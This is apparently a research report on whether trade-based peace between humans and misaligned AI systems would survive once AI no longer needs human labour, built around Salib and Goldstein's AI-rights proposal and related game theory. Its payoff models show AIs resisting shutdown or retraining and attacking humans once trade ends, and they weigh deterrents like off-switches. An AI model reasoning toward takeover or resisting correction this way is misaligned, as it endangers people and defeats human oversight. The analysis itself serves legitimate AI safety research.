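# Which mechanisms of commercial peace would survive if AI no longer needed humans economically

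## How trade is thought to prevent war, and what AI self-sufficiency would change

Commercial peace is the thesis that economic ties between parties make violent conflict between them less likely. Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, new English edition 2024) that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. Immanuel Kant and Norman Angell are usually cited next, as they are in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kant predicted in 1795 that a spirit of commerce incompatible with war would eventually take hold in every nation. Angell argued on the eve of the First World War that interdependence had made a war between great powers too costly to pursue.

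In *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, the political scientist Patrick McDonald treats July 1914 as the most crucial test of the first era of globalization, which it failed. He still thinks commerce restrains war more strongly than most scholars believe, but only where private property and competitive markets dominate the economies involved. Recent statistics also tend to support Montesquieu. CSIS reports an estimate that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their risk of armed conflict by roughly 30 percent.

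Even a solid causal estimate does not explain why trade has this effect. The reason matters a great deal if one trading partner might stop needing the other, as AI systems could stop needing humans. One proposal for keeping the peace with AI, giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, relies directly on the commercial peace. The concern is greatest for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their makers and other people do not want. If trade ended, such systems would have no fondness for humans to keep them peaceful.

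### Five channels

Writers have proposed several ways that economic ties reduce conflict. Five of these, which this report calls channels, could plausibly operate between humans and AI.

The first mechanism is the opportunity cost of conflict, meaning the future gains from trade that a party gives up by fighting its trading partner. For example, a baker with a grudge against the village miller doesn't break his windows, because she will need to buy flour from him again.

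Markets also give states a way to signal resolve. A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because a party without it would not accept the loss involved. For example, a builder who walks off a profitable job over an unpaid invoice is more convincing than one who sends ten angry letters.

Capital-market integration means that the parties hold investments in each other's economies and can move them freely. Someone who owns a third of a restaurant does not want it to burn down, even if he dislikes the cook.

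Trade can also cause preference change, a lasting change in how a party values others or the use of force. Montesquieu had this in mind too when he wrote that gentle morals and commerce are found in the same places. A shopkeeper who has served an immigrant family for twenty years may oppose their deportation long after they have started shopping elsewhere.

The last mechanism is shared institutions, which are the laws, courts, associations and customs that both sides use and help to enforce. Two stallholders who cannot stand each other take their quarrel to the market committee because each will want its rulings to be respected in the next dispute.

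The examples differ in how long the reason for restraint lasts. The baker's disappears when she buys her own mill. The shopkeeper's no longer depends on whether the family shops there, and the part-owner's depends on his shares, whether or not he eats at the restaurant.

### War as a failed bargain

A theory of why wars happen helps show what each of these channels has to accomplish. The standard theory comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would have settled, and Fearon set out to explain why they don't.

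Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, illustrate this with small numbers. Two states, A and B, compete over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side $20. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, which in whole dollars means anything from 31–69 to 69–31. These splits make up the bargaining range.

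This example involves no trade. The range exists because fighting is expensive, and its width, $40, is the sum of the two sides' war costs. So the end of trade between humans and AI would not by itself mean war. But peace in this model can leave one side with very little. If A wins 95 times in 100 and loses only $2 by fighting, war is worth $93 to A, so B can keep at most $7 without a war.

Bargains fail, in Fearon's account, for essentially two reasons. (He allowed a third, stakes that nobody can divide, but found it less compelling, and Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems, the second reason below.)

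The first reason is that states have private information and an incentive to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew what its reformed army could do. It could not simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

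In the $100 example, suppose fighting would cost B anywhere from $0 to $40, and only B knows the figure. B will claim a low cost whatever the truth is, so A has to guess. Gartzke and colleagues have A offer $30, the least that a B with average costs would accept. The half of possible Bs with lower costs refuse and fight.

If each side also gains $10 a year from trade that a war would destroy, B has more to lose by fighting. Gartzke and colleagues argue that the bargain absorbs this opportunity cost of conflict and leaves the risk of war unchanged, because A also knows B has more to lose and offers less. A now offers $20, trade makes up the other $10, and exactly the same Bs fight as before.

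The example does not quite support that result, because an offer pitched at the average B is not A's best offer. Without trade, A does better offering $40. Only a quarter of possible Bs then refuse, and A expects $52.50, against $50 from offering $30. With trade, A's best offer is again $40, but now every B accepts it, and A expects $70, against $60 from offering $20. So if A bargains as well as it can, trade reduces the risk of war from one in four to zero on the paper's own numbers. A bargains less greedily because it would now lose its own gains from trade if B refused. Trade worth $5 to each side would only halve the risk. Gartzke and colleagues claim their result for symmetric bargains in general and offer the numbers only as an illustration, so this doesn't refute them outright, but it is a good reason not to dismiss the opportunity cost of conflict on theoretical grounds.

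They argue that trade can help prevent war by giving states a way to signal that they are ready to fight. Suppose B can cut off the trade before A makes its offer. If B is bluffing because war would be very expensive for it, it wants to keep the $10, whereas a B that is ready to fight expects to lose the $10 anyway and gives it up more easily. When B cuts off the trade, A learns that B is ready to fight and improves its offer. Losing the trade hurts both sides a little, but it reveals what they would otherwise have learned by going to war.

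The second reason for failure is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power or interests change. Fearon illustrates the general problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, and the usual remedy of punishing a cheat in the next round fails because the victim would be dead.

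The same thing can happen with the $100. If whoever attacks first wins three times in four, each side expects 75 − 20 = $55 from striking first. Keeping both from attacking would take $110, so no split of the $100 is safe. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large and thought shifts in power mattered more in practice. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, but A is certain to win any war ten years from now. War will then be worth $80 to A, and no promise A makes now can stop it from demanding that much. Leaving aside what B enjoys in the meantime, B can expect at most $20 if it waits, compared with $30 from a war today.

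AI is widely expected to gain power relative to humans. A system that honestly reports its intentions today still cannot bind its far more capable successors, and humans who foresee this have their own motive to act early. Better signalling does not solve this commitment problem, because it arises even when nobody is hiding anything. Gartzke and colleagues note that they address only the information problem, so their case for markets as a source of peace does not cover commitment. A shared institution that can enforce agreements would help, as would a change in the parties' preferences.

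### Doing without humans, and gaining nothing from them

Discussions of AI and trade tend to conflate two thresholds. The first is economic self-sufficiency, when AI systems can maintain and expand themselves without human labour, goods or services. The second, which comes later, is the end of gains from trade, when AI systems would gain more by using their resources themselves than by using them to trade with humans. Reaching the first threshold does not imply reaching the second, just as a surgeon who can mow her own lawn can still gain by paying a neighbour to do it.

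The boy may even be worse than she is at mowing, but he has a comparative advantage in it. A comparative advantage is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even one that is better at every task. For an hour of mowing, she gives up an hour of surgery and he gives up an hour of television.

This argument is correct, but people sometimes rely on it too much. It doesn't guarantee that the boy's wage will stay above any particular level, and it leaves out the cost of dealing with him. If an hour of human work saves an AI system $2 of computing, but instructing the human and checking the result costs $3, the trade won't happen, even if the human has a comparative advantage. And an AI system that wanted the land and energy that keep the human alive might gain more by taking them than by any trade.

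Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, draws a similar distinction in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when AI can just barely keep it going without people, parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the humans would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, where a grandmaster paired with a chess program can still draw, but only by deferring to the program on every move.

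Adequacy in AI production, which includes the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants, corresponds roughly to economic self-sufficiency. Supremacy in AI production would come close to ending gains from trade, but an AI system could in principle shut humans out of chip-making and still buy something else from them. Cotra doubts that much trade would be left, because she thinks supremacy in AI production would bring supremacy at practically any task with a measurable physical outcome.

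Between the thresholds, AI systems could survive the loss of every human but would be poorer for it. All five channels, including the opportunity cost of conflict, might still work during this period. No one knows how long the period would last.

### What AI still needs people for

Neither threshold has been crossed. In January 2026, Cotra posed a version of the first in Planned Obsolescence, asking whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They clearly could not today. They would have to keep the power on, repair the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations to run the chips.

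In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, pressed Cotra on the details. His best example is chip fabrication. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which setting stops which fault, is in the heads of people in Taiwan. He also points to work that needs someone on site, such as climbing a telephone pole or working at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do such work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

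The need for human workers is easiest to see in construction. Fortune (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution calling the shortage of electricians "a leading barrier to data center construction", and reports an estimate by the electricians' union, which has an interest in a high figure, that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* also ranks skilled labour alongside chips and power as a binding constraint, and lists pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians as well as electricians. Ma (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that American construction as a whole needs 349,000 new workers this year and 456,000 in 2027.

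Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people in total, though she says nobody has mapped this. She thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

The commercial peace depends on how many people AI systems need, as well as on when they stop needing any. Cotra points out that once AI systems need only a few thousand people, they could get them through coercion or from a handful of willing defectors. An AI system that depends on a thousand technicians has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but that reason does not extend to the other eight billion of us. For now, AI systems mostly don't buy anything on their own account. The company building the data center needs the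 electricians, so whatever restraint this dependence produces today works through the systems' owners.

### The test

Nobody knows when AI might become economically self-sufficient, so we start by assuming that human labour and goods are already worth nothing to it. We then consider whether each channel through which trade is thought to prevent war would still give AI a reason for peace.

In the $100 example, trade stops once it brings AI nothing. Without their $10 from trade, both sides have less to lose by fighting, and the risk of war returns to one in four. The $100 they could fight over remains, because humans whose work is worth nothing to AI would still be living on land and using energy that AI systems could put to other purposes.

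Ending AI's economic need for humans would not by itself spare the AI side losses from war, abolish property rights or courts, or undo any effect that years of dealing with humans may have had on an AI system's preferences. These could all fail for other reasons, and even a channel that passes the test supplies only a reason for peace, which a large enough prize might outweigh. A channel that fails the test may still be worth having for as long as AI needs human workers such as electricians.

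## A proposal to keep the peace by giving AIs contract and property rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property, and sue people who damage them or their property. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They defend these rights purely as a way to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Companies already have all three rights without needing to be conscious.

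The case for this proposal rests on a simple game with numerical payoffs, which we can change to see what happens once trade with humans is worth nothing. The game concerns AI systems that are at least partly misaligned and that plan around what others will do. They are powerful enough that people can't be sure of controlling them, but not powerful enough to be sure of defeating people.

### Why both sides attack under present law

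Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The company then has a strong reason to shut the system down or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a strong reason to resist. But the police and the courts would back the company, so a system that resisted would face opposition from far more people than its owner.

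Salib and Goldstein reduce this to two options for each side, attacking and leaving the other alone. A human attack means shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side tries to make its attack final, because an opponent that survives will strike back. Peace just means that each side gets on with its own business using its share of the world's resources. (Talking to the podcaster Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib is happy for the AIs to have Jupiter.)

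| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AIs do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that relations between humans and AIs might have a friendlier structure, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

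Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. Suppose such a right leaves an obedient AI system with a payoff of 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The system would rather obey than rebel and get 1,000, and humans would rather get 3,500 than leave the system alone and get 3,000.

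This arrangement is fragile, though. If exploiting the system brought in only 3,999, no division could give both the system more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The arrangement also lacks credibility. Everything the system gains from such a right comes at humans' expense, so it will expect them to withdraw the right as soon as they can.

### What small contracts add

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary commerce instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use however it chose.

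Without enforceable contracts, a small deal like this is a prisoner's dilemma too. Each side gets 3 if both keep the deal, but a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. Expecting this, they don't trade and get 1 each. If the seller can go to court, a buyer who cheats gets only 2, so both sides keep the deal and get 3 each.

Each party earns only 3 from a trade, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while the parties can keep trading. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have yielded.

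Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without any new law, since people mostly keep their word to those they will deal with again. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot but thought that it builds on law. At present, an AI system's owner could empty the system's account, and the money would legally have been the owner's all along. Reputation also works best in small communities where the same people keep meeting.

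Courts make the individual deals possible in this scheme, but what prevents a takeover is the value of all the deals still to come. The scheme therefore relies on the opportunity cost of conflict. (The Indian and Israeli studies that Salib and Goldstein cite in support have more to do with institutions and ownership.)

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade doesn't remove the possibility of both sides attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each has to be confident that the other will hold back. How confident each must be depends on how much trade lies ahead. From here on, calculations without a credited source are this report's own, based on Salib and Goldstein's numbers.

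Holding back becomes worthwhile with 1,667 rounds of trade ahead, but only for a side that is 99.9 percent sure that the other will do the same. With 2,000 rounds ahead, it needs to be 50 percent sure, and with 3,334 rounds, about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein say that the usual criteria for choosing between two stable outcomes favour cooperation here. However, one of the criteria they name, which takes account of the risk of being wrong about the other side, favours it only above 2,000 rounds.

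The proposal is to build this trust by granting the rights early, while humans could still make AI systems work for nothing. Giving that up would be a costly signal of human intentions. But humans wouldn't learn from it what the AIs intend to do later, when the AIs have less to gain from trade.

### Impatience, and a game with a foreseeable end

The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on valuing a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to win, but this is true only up to a point.

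Let δ be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives one round later. Trade that goes on forever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000 and the footnote is right, because trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. If δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, and no number of rounds is enough.

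How demanding a δ of 0.9994 is depends on how long a round lasts. Salib described the choice to Filan as one that humans and AIs face every day. With daily rounds, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing gains a year away at about 80 percent of gains today, which doesn't require unusual patience. With yearly rounds, it means valuing them at 99.94 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the model can't show which case is closer to the truth.

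Discounting also accounts for the risk that trade will stop. A perfectly patient party that sees a 1-in-1,000 chance in each round that trade will end for good is in the same position as one with a δ of 0.999. It can expect about 1,000 more rounds, worth 3,000 in total.

Now suppose everyone knows that human work will be worth nothing to AIs after round T. In the game as written, an attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000 and cancels whatever it had earned by trading. An AI system with 5,100 in past earnings would then be worse off for winning a war, which makes little sense if it has already spent those earnings on its goals. We therefore also assume that both sides keep what they have earned.

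Once trade has ended, the AIs are back in the original dilemma, where attacking yields 5,000 and leaving humans alone yields 3,000. Their best plan is to trade until round T and then attack. If T is 1,000, this yields 3,000 from trade and 5,000 from the attack, compared with only 5,000 from attacking at the start.

Humans who expect this can wait, collecting 3 a round until T and then losing everything, or strike now and get 5,000. If T is 1,000, waiting is worth only 3,000. Whenever T is below 1,667, humans do better by striking first, even though the AIs are still content to trade with them at that point.

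A later date doesn't secure peace either. If T is 3,000, waiting passively for the AIs to attack is worth 9,000 to humans, which beats striking today. But humans would do better by trading for 2,999 rounds and striking just before the AIs do. The AIs can work this out and strike a round earlier, humans can anticipate that, and so on back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein note that peace in their model requires a game without a predetermined end. They think such a game plausibly models the future because they expect human work to stay valuable for a long time, perhaps indefinitely.

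In reality nobody will know the date, which prevents this unravelling but doesn't remove the temptation to strike first. Suppose each round carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that human work loses its value for good and the AIs attack. Waiting is then worth about 3,000 to humans, while a successful first strike is still worth 5,000. AIs that recognize this incentive have their own reason to attack early, and if both sides attack, each gets 1,000.

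Whether trade would keep the peace depends on how much each trade is worth relative to an attack. Cotra estimates that AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. If trade lasted exactly ten years, daily rounds would bring each side 10,950, more than twice the value of an attack. Monthly rounds would bring each side 360, which is less than the value of an attack.

### Shifting power

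A separate paper, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to war between humans and AI and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. He argues that such a war is relatively likely, for three reasons. First, AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Second, they would struggle to agree on limits to the fighting. Human armies can agree to spare cities or civilians because both sides have them, but AI systems may have neither. Third, the balance of power keeps shifting. AI systems improve as they get more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may start to improve themselves, so both sides would expect the terms of any bargain they strike today to change.

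Salib and Goldstein think that trade avoids this problem, because power shifts concern how to divide a fixed pie and trade makes the pie bigger. Their numbers partly support this. Suppose the AIs become strong enough to take everything without destroying any of it. Victory would then give them the full 6,000 in the original game, which is 1,000 more than before. Endless trade would still be worth more to them if δ is above 0.9995, compared with 0.9994 before. As long as trade keeps its value, growing AI strength hardly changes what the AIs should do.

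However, trade is unlikely to keep its value as AIs grow stronger, because the improvements that make an AI system harder to defeat will often make it better at the jobs it was paying humans to do. If the value of trade fell from 3 a round to 0.3, the AIs would need 16,667 rounds to earn as much as they could get from an attack.

Contract and property rights might even hasten all this, since AIs could spend their earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically assured in their model without these rights, so at worst the rights delay it. They admit that a delayed war could be much worse for humans, who might have had some chance of winning the earlier one.

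Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, investing in weapons or political influence, or getting better at certain jobs that humans still do best. In his solo paper, Goldstein also recommends capping AI capabilities.

The ban on learning human jobs would use the law to delay the end of trade, and it would work only while someone could enforce it against the AIs. One penalty Salib and Goldstein have in mind is losing the right to trade, but that would deter AIs less as trade became less valuable. A government strong enough to limit AI capabilities by other means would already have much of the protection that trade was supposed to provide.

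### What would keep a human worth hiring

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable long after AI systems have become better than humans at every job, because of comparative advantage. The surgeon in the earlier example pays a neighbour to mow her lawn because her own time is limited. An AI system can copy itself, so it is limited instead by whatever the copies need, most likely computer chips or energy.

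They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always has a better use for its resources than repairing its own servers. To see whether it should hire a human for the repairs, suppose that doing one itself takes an hour on a scarce chip and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human needs no chip time but uses 20 kilowatt-hours, counting food, heating and the drive to work. (These figures are invented.)

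If the system is short of chips and has energy to spare, it should hire the human. Doing so uses an extra 18 kilowatt-hours but frees an hour for the system to search for primes. Making the system more intelligent doesn't weaken this reasoning, and could strengthen it if the system can then find more primes in that hour.

If energy is the scarce input, having a human do the job uses ten times as much of it as the system would use to do the job itself. Humans also use energy when they aren't repairing anything. In this case, Salib and Goldstein write, the system has a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark."

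They are fairly optimistic about which input will be scarce. They suggest that a very capable AI system short of energy might help to develop fusion power and then be limited by a shortage of chips. This is possible, but a system that can build fusion reactors can presumably build chip factories too. Chips are made from common materials with a great deal of energy and machinery, so over a long enough period a shortage of chips may become a shortage of energy, land or something else that humans also use.

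Humans also own resources that AIs might want to buy, even if human labour is worth nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until humans have sold them.

They acknowledge that if humans run out of things to offer, private law rights would "generate no human safety", and the AIs' dominant strategy would again be to seize what humans have.

Their argument against a bare right not to be deleted helps explain why. They expected humans to go back on that right because honouring it cost them something and brought them nothing in return. Once human work is worthless, human property puts AIs in the same position. Every field and power station that humans keep is one that AIs can't use, and leaving it alone brings them no trade. (AIs might still respect property for the sake of their dealings with each other, but that reason doesn't come from trade with humans.)

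### Could AI find better trading partners?

The argument from comparative advantage assumes that an AI system chooses between hiring a human and doing the job itself, and that the human will be there either way. An AI system able to remove humans could also replace them with something more profitable, just as a landlord who makes a profit on one tenant may still evict him for another who pays more.

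In Salib and Goldstein's game, AIs that attack humans lose 3 a round in trade. If they could use the land and energy humans had used to run robots or other AI systems worth 2 a round to them, they would lose only 1 a round. Trade with humans would then take more than 5,000 rounds to become worth more than an attack, and δ would have to be above 0.9998 to keep the peace. If the replacements were worth 3 a round or more, the AIs would lose nothing by ending trade, and humans would be unprotected however patient the AIs were.

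For the scheme to work, humans would have to be more useful to AIs than anything else that could run on the same resources. This is a much harder test than having a comparative advantage, which almost everyone has in something. The AI system in this example still gains from trade, so the replacement objection can defeat the scheme well before human work becomes worthless.

Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs would have an incentive to make humans more productive, perhaps by developing brain implants, much as American firms invest in training workers abroad. But AIs would have an incentive to spend the money on robots instead if robots gave a better return.

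A better reply is that replacements take time to build and would have to be kept under control. An AI system that attacked before they were ready would be short of workers. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, mentions a similar argument by the economist Joshua Gans. An AI system bent on making paperclips might hold back from seizing everything, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control. Leaving humans in place could look safer. How much this protects humans depends on how hard it is for one AI system to build another that it can trust, which nobody knows.

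### Thompson's three restraints on a superintelligence

Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems so powerful that they have nothing to fear from humans. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers these systems. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own and produce the zinc. If a government could punish theft severely enough, the superintelligence would buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then supposes that no government can do this, and finds three other reasons for the superintelligence not to steal.

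The first is competition among several equally strong superintelligences. Each controls a territory, and humans can move from one territory to another. If a superintelligence takes everything, some humans will move their zinc production to a rival's territory. To keep them from leaving, it therefore takes a smaller share.

Even if humans have nowhere to go, the superintelligence still has a reason not to take everything they produce, because people who lose everything have little incentive to make more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled autocrat taxes his subjects instead of plundering them.

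Suppose the superintelligence can either plunder 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, or tax humans 40 units a year indefinitely. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is worth 40/(1 − δ) and plundering is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ), so taxing is at least as good if δ is at least two-thirds. The figures are invented, but the condition is Thompson's and also applies when there is competition. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

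His remaining restraint is trade on credit. Here the superintelligence has only one chance to deal with humans and no stake in their future. It would steal any zinc it found, so humans produce only enough to live on. To get more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the extra zinc is worth 80 to it, and ignoring humans and doing something else is worth 50. The superintelligence will pay if zinc delivered later is worth at least five-eighths as much to it as zinc delivered today.

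Only the last of these outcomes is very pleasant for humans. Thompson himself says that the superintelligence with a stake in human output could be a slave-owner that looks after its slaves because healthy slaves produce more.

All three restraints work only if the superintelligence values human output. If it doesn't, losing humans to a rival does it no harm. It has no stake in zinc it doesn't want. And people who threaten to stop making a product can't get an advance from someone who has no use for that product.

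Thompson explains in a footnote that humans would have something to offer such a powerful system because of comparative advantage. His argument therefore has the same weak point as Salib and Goldstein's, even though he considers a stronger AI.

Competition might still protect humans a little. They could flee to a superintelligence that was kinder than the rest, and Thompson allows that a rival may take less because it is more benevolent. But it would be sparing them because of its preferences, with no commercial reason to do so.

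He concludes that the worst outcome for humans can happen only if the superintelligence is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor leave. His model leaves out the land that humans live on. Suppose the superintelligence could clear them off it and install solar panels that bring in 60 a year, while taxing them brings in 40. Clearing the land would then bring in more, however patient the superintelligence is, so patience protects humans only while taxing them yields more than the best other use of their land.

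Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs no human inputs. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still harm humans as a side effect, for example through pollution. Humans might then pay it to stop.

The proposal works better for an AI system that doesn't need human workers than for one that wants nothing humans have, since the second would have no reason to trade. If the system wanted human land, humans could offer some of it in exchange for keeping the rest. But the system would prefer that offer only if it expected to lose more by seizing the rest than the rest was worth to it.

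### What fighting costs without any trade

Salib and Goldstein treat the losses from fighting separately from the loss of trade. Weapons use up resources, war destroys part of what both sides want, and the attacker may lose. Their example works like the earlier one with $100. War destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects an average of 40 percent from war and prefers any settlement that gives it more.

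Their main game also includes the losses from fighting, but they are too small to keep the peace. Humans and AIs have 6,000 between them if they leave each other alone, and a one-sided attack destroys 1,000 of it. The attacker takes the remaining 5,000, which is 2,000 more than it would have had in peace.

The two examples have different outcomes once trade has ended. In the example with even odds, both sides still prefer a settlement because starting the war gives no advantage. In the main game, both sides attack because striking first does give an advantage. Whether humans could survive once AIs no longer needed them economically may depend a good deal on how much a surprise attack would improve the AIs' chances.

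The expected losses from fighting would prevent an attack in the main game only if a one-sided attack left the attacker with an expected payoff below 3,000. The attack would have to destroy more than half of everything or run a serious risk of failing. An emergency off-switch that stopped an AI attack more than 40 percent of the time would be enough, because it would bring the AIs' expected gain below 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also argue that an imperfect off-switch could deter AIs. As long as each side trusted the other not to strike first, they could then leave each other alone without a contract.

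But humans could use an off-switch to attack as well as to defend themselves, so AIs that feared an attack would have a reason to strike first. Another of Salib and Goldstein's suggestions has less of this problem. Humans could set up a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. This would hurt the AIs badly but humans only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. It would make victory less valuable to the AIs without doing much to help humans win a war they started.

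None of these deterrents depends on human labour or goods being worth anything. They would instead fail if an AI system could win a war before humans could do any damage. Salib and Goldstein think only a very powerful system could do that. They say at one point that rights would make matters worse only if an AI system both stopped fearing a war and stopped gaining from trade. But under the payoffs in their main game, no longer gaining from trade is enough, because AIs still choose to attack when they have plenty to fear from a war.

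## Air freight and war: does losing trade restrain states?

Salib and Goldstein's scheme depends on each side refraining from attack because it would lose trade. States have faced a similar choice for centuries, but it is hard to tell from their record whether trade restrained them. Neighbours trade a lot and also fight a lot, while allies trade more and fight less. War itself cuts trade, so countries at peace would trade more than countries at war even if trade did nothing for peace. Gartzke and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Morrow's point that firms avoid trading where they expect conflict, so trade can appear to promote peace simply because firms chose peaceful places to trade.

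To find out whether trade itself prevents conflict, researchers need to study trade that grew for reasons unrelated to politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such trade in the history of aviation.

### Trade that arrived by air

From the 1960s onwards, long-range jets and dedicated freighters made it cheaper to fly goods between countries. Countries gained more from this when the sea route between them was much longer than the air route. In an example from CSIS, a ship travelling between Lithuania and Iraq sails 14,000 kilometres via the Suez Canal, while a plane flies less than 3,000, so aviation cut the effective distance by nearly 80 percent. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so better aircraft made little difference to their trade.

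Feyrer (2009), in *Trade and Income*, had already used this contrast to measure how trade affects incomes. Earlier researchers had relied on fixed geography, comparing well-placed countries with remote ones. But well-placed countries may also have better institutions or lie further from the equator, and either might be why they are rich. These features hardly change from one decade to the next, whereas aircraft changed a great deal. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq fight less as planes improve, while pairs like Germany and Norway fight as often as before, a fixed feature of the countries can't explain the difference.

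Feng and colleagues applied the method to pairs of countries across the world from 1962 to 2014. Where aviation raised trade, conflicts became rarer and less intense. The estimate that doubling trade between two countries cuts their risk of conflict by roughly 30 percent comes from this paper. Christopher Meissner, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the CSIS essay that reports the figure. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, especially in China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines.

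The 30 percent reduction is relative to the starting risk. If a pair of countries had a 1-in-100 chance of a clash this year, doubling their trade would lower it to 0.7 in 100. If the same proportion held in reverse, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43 percent. But the estimate can't be extended to a complete loss of trade, which is the case that matters most with AI, because repeated halving never reaches zero.

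A second test uses a sudden change in 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace and shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and Feng and colleagues again found that conflict fell. The Cold War was thawing in the same years, which could also explain the fall, although the country pairs studied don't include the Soviet Union itself.

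Both tests have another weakness because planes carry people as well as goods. Söderlund (2020), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, studied the same opening of Soviet airspace and estimated that the cost of business travel accounts for 85 percent of the frictions that make trade decline with distance. He thinks this is probably because trade depends on people meeting face to face. If so, cheaper flights could have reduced conflict partly through those meetings, even when they led to no trade. Feng and colleagues report that their result withstands a wide range of other explanations, but personal contact is hard to hold constant when the increase in trade came from cheaper flights.

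Even if trade caused the entire fall, the estimate doesn't show how. Countries that trade more have more to lose by fighting, but they also tend to invest in each other, sign agreements, and form ties they can cut in a crisis to show resolve. Their people may also come to like each other. Any of these five channels could produce a fall of 30 percent.

Feng and colleagues also found that trade makes strategic rivalry less likely, where rivalry means that two governments regard each other as competitors and threatening enemies. This could reflect preference change, but a government might also stop seeing a trading partner as a threat because it has noticed how much the partner would lose by attacking. In that case the opportunity cost of conflict would explain the friendlier view, which would last only as long as the trade. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case in which the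 trade ended and the parties went on living side by side.

### The older statistical dispute

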